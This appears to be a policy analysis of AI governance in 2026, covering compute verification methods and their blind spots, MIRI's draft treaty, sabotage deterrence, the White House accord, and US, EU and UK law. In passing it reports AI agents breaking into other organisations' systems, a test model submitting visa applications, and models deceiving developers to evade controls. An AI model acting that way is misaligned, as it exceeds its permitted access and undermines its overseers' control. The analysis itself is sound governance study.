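| Sales and supply records | Who bought chips, even in small numbers | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Satellite images | Sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, from their size, heat and cooling equipment | Most smaller sites, and what the chips are doing |
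| Electricity use | Sites of about the same size | Small sites, and data centres disguised as other heavy users of power |
| Visits by inspectors | Whether a building holds chips, reliably down to about 100 | Buildings that nobody suspects |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | Where chips are, and eventually what they are running | Chips whose owners refuse the software update, or that a government has tampered with |
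| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger shows what outsiders can already do. They bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, which gave a capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred colours on the fans suggested they were turning. One group of buildings looked almost identical to the others but had far fewer cooling towers, so it probably held no powerful AI chips.

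But the estimate of 81,000 has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. A hidden cluster of 10,000 is small enough to go unnoticed within that range, and by Scher and colleagues' figures it could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. The images also cannot show whether a site is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without rules like those that require banks to identify their customers.

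Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more. Slow cables between chips would make large training runs impractical while allowing ordinary use, because training usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the same result. However, reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model and recording what it does, so training is now harder to distinguish from use.

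Chips that reported their own activity would reduce the need for inspectors to visit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist secret cheating by a government. They think engineers could then modify existing chips in one or two years, provided inspectors had already found those chips. Until then, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off.

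Whistleblowers might be the best defence against a small secret project, because it would leave few physical traces. The draft promises them and their families asylum. Asylum would help an engineer who could leave the country, but a worker at a Chinese or American military laboratory might never have the chance.

These methods look strong enough to catch a secret data center the size of Colossus, and probably one a tenth as large. They are much weaker against a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. How much that matters depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs.

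### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues is unusually detailed, with fifteen articles modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they say could take decades. People could keep using today's models in the meantime.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
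| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause and a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which avoids much of the difficulty of defining the term.

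Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. A cluster of 16 would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hobbyist could not easily break the rules, even on purpose.

Better training methods would weaken this limit, as they would any fixed limit on compute. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after four years 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. They therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that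 the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

A ban on research is harder to justify than a limit on chips. It would restrict what scientists may publish and teach, and it might conflict with the American constitution's protection of free speech. The nearest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress.

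The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other powers could join later. The council would make every decision by consensus. If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a surprise inspection, and the suspect would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval.

The requirement for consensus is a serious weakness, because China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this part of the draft, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft does let each country use its own spies and satellites. American and Chinese inspectors would also already be at declared sites, but surprise inspections are meant to find undeclared ones.

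The council could respond to violations by calling for sanctions or making a country give up its chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Other members would agree not to treat this as aggression, and the attacker would have to say publicly what would make it stop. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large clusters first.

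These threats might work against a small country but are much less credible against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also list drawbacks of their plan, which include lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead and a risk that inspections would leak secrets. Governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

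The draft as written is also no longer sufficient. In 2025 models did not seem able to speed up AI research much, so Scher and colleagues concentrated on preventing new training. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this has changed. An agreement signed today would also have to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research, which Scher's group says would need more intrusive controls. This supports the group's warning that waiting makes a deal harder to verify.

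### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate it, and that the rival, expecting this, would have reason not to try. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

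Sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a state could attack power plants or data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this sequence clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build data centres away from cities.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a voluntary moratorium is unlikely to work. Military leaders want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a fair criticism of the 2023 pause letter. It applies less to the later MIRI draft, which provides for inspections and, as a last resort, the threat of force.

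Deterrence has the advantage of not needing a signed agreement, but a state would have to know how close its rival was to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this is much harder than proponents of the strategy assume, so a government might miss a real breakthrough or attack because it wrongly believed a rival had made one.

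As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that a rival is bidding for dominance. Suppose also that intelligence agencies detect a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time when there is none. They would raise a correct alarm in 9% of years and a false one in 4.5%, so a third of all alarms would be false. Each false alarm could lead to an attack on a country with nuclear weapons.

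Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, also disputed the comparison with the Cold War in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but sabotage would have to happen while the rival was still only doing research, which gives both sides a reason to act early. A rival might also respond by moving its data centres underground, where outsiders would know less about them.

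Sabotage is probably more dangerous as a policy by itself than as the last step of an agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a country would know the exact limit and could invite inspectors to show that it had stayed within it. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, it would have to guess what its rivals would tolerate. A government that rejects agreements may still end up relying on sabotage, whether or not it announces a strategy.

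### What governments have done

Governments have talked a lot about AI since the summer's break-ins but have not agreed on any limits to its development. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that during the UN General Assembly in September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. In his farewell address, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

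| Initiative | Main content | Would it limit development? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | People, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons | No, it limits one use |
| China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2025 | Shared standards, and wider access to AI for poorer countries | No |
| US–China hotline, September 2026 | Reports of AI incidents | No, it shares information |
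| Declaration by 22 countries, September 2026 | AI must stay under human control | No, it states a principle |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents | No, it mainly shares information |
| Guterres's call, November 2026 | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Possibly, depending on what countries agree |
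| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use | Not in the plans announced so far |

The hotline may be the most useful of these in the near term, because it would connect the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. During a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps to set it up, in the same month that Trump rejected global governance at the UN. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But a call would help only if the Americans knew what had happened, and in July OpenAI itself did not know for several days.

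Scher and colleagues suggest six stages for reaching a full agreement. The second includes secure lines between American and Chinese officials, confidential reports between the two governments on their most important systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Actual limits would come in the third. Advance notice would be a sensible next step, since it would test whether each side told the truth before either had given anything up.

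China's own proposals mostly concern access. Premier Li Qiang suggested the new organisation at a conference in Shanghai and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Poorer countries have good reason to welcome this message, but an organisation that spreads AI more widely would not slow frontier development. The United States has not offered China a limit on frontier development, so China's willingness to accept one for its own developers remains untested.

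Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call on November 9, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and its phrase "where appropriate" presumably lets a company decide that a test is unnecessary.

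Two weeks later Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on December 31, so his successor would have to do most of the work. Other countries could still sign if the United States refused, but the framework would leave out most of the leading developers.

Those countries could still pressure the companies. Aguirre wants every government to bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. A company that earns a large share of its revenue in Europe might accept outside testing to keep its customers there, even without an American law. Market bans would do less to limit open-weight models and models that a company uses only internally.

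Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek the Manchester Compact. In a November 30 speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could include the two countries missing from the Paris Call. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could effectively veto the compact.

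Even a strong compact would need national laws to bind companies. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If other governments also wait for an agreement before they legislate, companies will face few new rules in the meantime.

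## What has become law so far, and what could pass next?

California and the European Union already have binding rules for the largest AI developers, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. These laws require companies to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents. None of them bans building superintelligence or requires a company to get permission before training a model.

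### California, New York and the EU

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; file disclosures with a new state office | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, keep technical records |
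| Time limit for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fines are by far the largest. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, or 400 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. The European Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, a power neither state law gives officials. But developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

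New York's law was originally stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to drop this prohibition, cut the fines and bring the law closer to California's.

California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report. The state could have answered that the exemption did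 not apply because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception.

California's law covers some models that a company never releases, because it requires the largest developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The EU's AI Act applies to models that a developer puts on the European market and largely exempts research before that point, so it may not cover a model that only the developer's staff use.

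No fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models appears to have become public by early December. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI denied this. Under SB 53, a company writes its own promises and the state's attorney general can sue if it breaks them, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

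### The June orders

The US has no comparable federal law. President Trump's July 2025 action plan treated AI as a race, mainly with China, and favoured a hands-off policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts that approach with the administration's later moves.

In late May 2026, the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI testing, then cancelled the event after Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to new models. On June 2, Trump signed a version that cut this to 30 days.

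Under that order, developers can offer the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities before they give it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run important infrastructure. The 30 days in the White House text run up to that limited release, so officials might see a model well before the public does. Developers can also work with the government to choose the partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, although some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs.

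Senator Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried about government overreach. He called the order's voluntary nature a "continuing fiction" and expected officials to use its open-ended terms to gain control over other parts of AI development, possibly including what models say.

Events soon gave Thierer some support. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed offline until July 1. Export-control law lets the department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners, including those in the United States. A company that sells to millions of people online would struggle to comply without switching the model off for everyone. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at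 the government's request.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. A developer may decline to show the government its model, but refusing is hard now that it knows officials can take the model off the market. Being offline for 19 days is expensive when rivals are still selling.

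That argument is convincing about the pressure on companies, though it rests on only two cases. But the arrangement differs from a licensing system in other ways. A drug company knows what evidence the regulator wants, roughly how long a decision will take and how to appeal. AI developers have no such assurance, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. So outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet, or whether officials apply the same one to every company.

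### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, after the summer's break-ins, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the accord, despite its name, is about today's AI.

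The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes one by one:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
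2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

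The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for companies that ignore it. Companies also seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

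The administration then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, or until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action." But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

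In early December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

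### Is the accord worth relying on?

The accord has some advantages. It covers training as well as release, which matters because OpenAI's worst incident involved a model it never intended to sell. It is also quick. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have auditors three months after signing, while the FRONTIER Act has been before Congress since July. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Early audits would also train people for a job that few can do now.

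Critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, pointed to the recent break-ins and said their consequences would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. The companies had already promised or started some of these measures before the accord, so it is hard to say how much the accord added.

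The audits are the weakest part of the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't say who may conduct them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify that they work, or agree to examine only the safest part of the business. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may offer them. The complaint is still a good one, since a favourable report means little if readers can't tell what the auditor looked at.

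A second problem is that companies may ignore their own staff. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team would not have helped much if executives had dismissed its warnings too. The board committee is supposed to prevent this, but it can do so only if its members are willing to overrule a chief executive who is racing competitors.

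The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's view seems more accurate. The accord is a reasonable stopgap for companies that already want to be careful, but it gives nobody the power to stop a company that doesn't.

### The fight over state laws

AI companies have long complained that they could face 50 different sets of state rules. Many want pre-emption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters of the state laws reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace them.

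Congress has refused to pre-empt state AI laws at least twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders then tried and failed to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that sought some of the same result without Congress. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too onerous and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

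A president cannot cancel a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. The order can still discourage other states from passing similar laws, especially poorer states that need the broadband money. It also called for a proposal to Congress, and the White House (2026) has since published a National Policy Framework that would pre-empt state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

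The effect of federal pre-emption would depend on which state laws it overrode. If Congress turned the accord's four layers into law and overrode every state law on frontier AI, companies would have a legal duty to hire auditors, but Californians could lose the published safety frameworks, the reports to the state and the protection for whistleblowers. A federal minimum that let states go further, as Amodei proposed in November, would avoid this loss, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

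### The new Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027, so the industry now needs Democratic support to get pre-emption. Democrats could ask for stronger federal rules in return.

The AI industry funded both sides of the campaign. Leading the Future, the best-funded industry group, raised $125 million in 2025, with Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among its main backers. It opposes state regulation and supports candidates who want a single, light national standard. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic would have to obey many of the rules these candidates support, though it would also have a say in writing them.

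The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly in the election and the pro-safety groups did well. It also found little sign that AI decided many votes, outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats' wide victory probably had other causes, so the result is weak evidence that voters punished candidates for opposing AI rules. Politicians may still become less afraid of the industry's money if they see that it had little effect.

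According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely. WilmerHale, a law firm with many corporate clients, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). Hearings are a safer prediction than legislation, because a committee can hold one without the agreement of the other party or the president. They could also be useful, since a committee could ask for the documents behind the June withdrawal or call the auditors whom companies hire under the accord.

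Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so sponsors will almost certainly need some Republicans. They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trump's term runs until January 2029. He has opposed a slowdown, but he has changed his mind on AI before. He pulled the testing order in May and signed a milder one less than two weeks later.

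### The Federal Trade Commission

Federal officials could impose binding duties on some companies without a new law. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began in the summer. It asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported.

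The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that falsely tells customers it contains its models securely could be engaging in deception. Such cases often end in a settlement that binds the company for 20 years and requires regular outside assessments. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking it. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

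This power might also make the accord slightly more than a moral commitment. A company that publicly promised to hire an independent auditor, then hired one that only pretended to audit it, might have deceived its customers. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the FTC's chairman as one of the heads of the Super Intelligence Force, so he is well placed to notice. But the accord's wording is so loose that a breach would be hard to prove.

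Consumer law is also an awkward way to regulate catastrophic risk. It mostly covers harm to customers and what companies tell them, but a runaway model might harm people who had never used it or read its safety policy. The FTC, whose chairman works closely with the White House, would also decide which companies to pursue. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", meaning a favourite villain of Trump's supporters, so Anthropic has some reason to worry about unequal treatment. But OpenAI also received a subpoena, and both companies had serious incidents to explain.

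### Britain's postponed bill

Britain has no binding law on frontier models, although the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised one to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than two years later, the Labour government has not introduced a bill. Prime Minister Burnham wants the Manchester Compact to come before a bill, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

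One argument for waiting is that the leading developers are mostly American, so a strict British law might lead them to delay releases in Britain without changing how they train models. Another is that Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models through voluntary cooperation, and companies might share less with a government that could fine them. But they can also withdraw that cooperation whenever a test becomes inconvenient. A short bill giving the institute a legal right to test models before their British release would not have to wait for the G20, and it would give Burnham a working example to show other countries.

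### Which rules are likeliest to pass?

WilmerHale predicts hearings and Transformer predicts stronger legislation, but these forecasts don't settle which kind of rule would come first. What Trump and the companies have already accepted is probably the best guide, and it points to mandatory outside audits, safety plans and incident reports. Trump signed the accord that calls for audits and mentions putting them into law, and his task force is building a system for reporting incidents. OpenAI supports the audits in the FRONTIER Act. That bill has sponsors from both parties, though they will have to reintroduce it in January if it doesn't pass before then.

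Such a law would probably include some pre-emption of state law, because Trump and many companies want it. The main uncertainty is how much. Democrats who have just won both houses have little reason to give up California's law for a weak federal one, and they could wait until 2029. Trump could veto a bill that left the states free to add their own rules. If neither side gives way, the state laws will remain the strictest binding rules on frontier models in the United States.

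A law letting the government block dangerous models is less likely but possible. Trump's June order rejects licensing, yet his Commerce Department has already forced a company to withdraw models. Companies might prefer a statute with clear standards and quick appeals over another surprise intervention like the one in June. Amodei supports giving the government such a power, and Democrats may consider it a fair exchange for accepting pre-emption.

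Speed limits and pauses are less likely to pass while Trump is president. A permanent ban on superintelligence looks least likely. It would need many Republican votes, and Trump would have to change his mind. Its main sponsors are also on the left of a party that has not adopted the idea. States could act sooner, since a governor's signature is easier to get than Trump's. But a state that banned training might mostly push it elsewhere, and California, where several of the leading companies are based, would have the most to lose.
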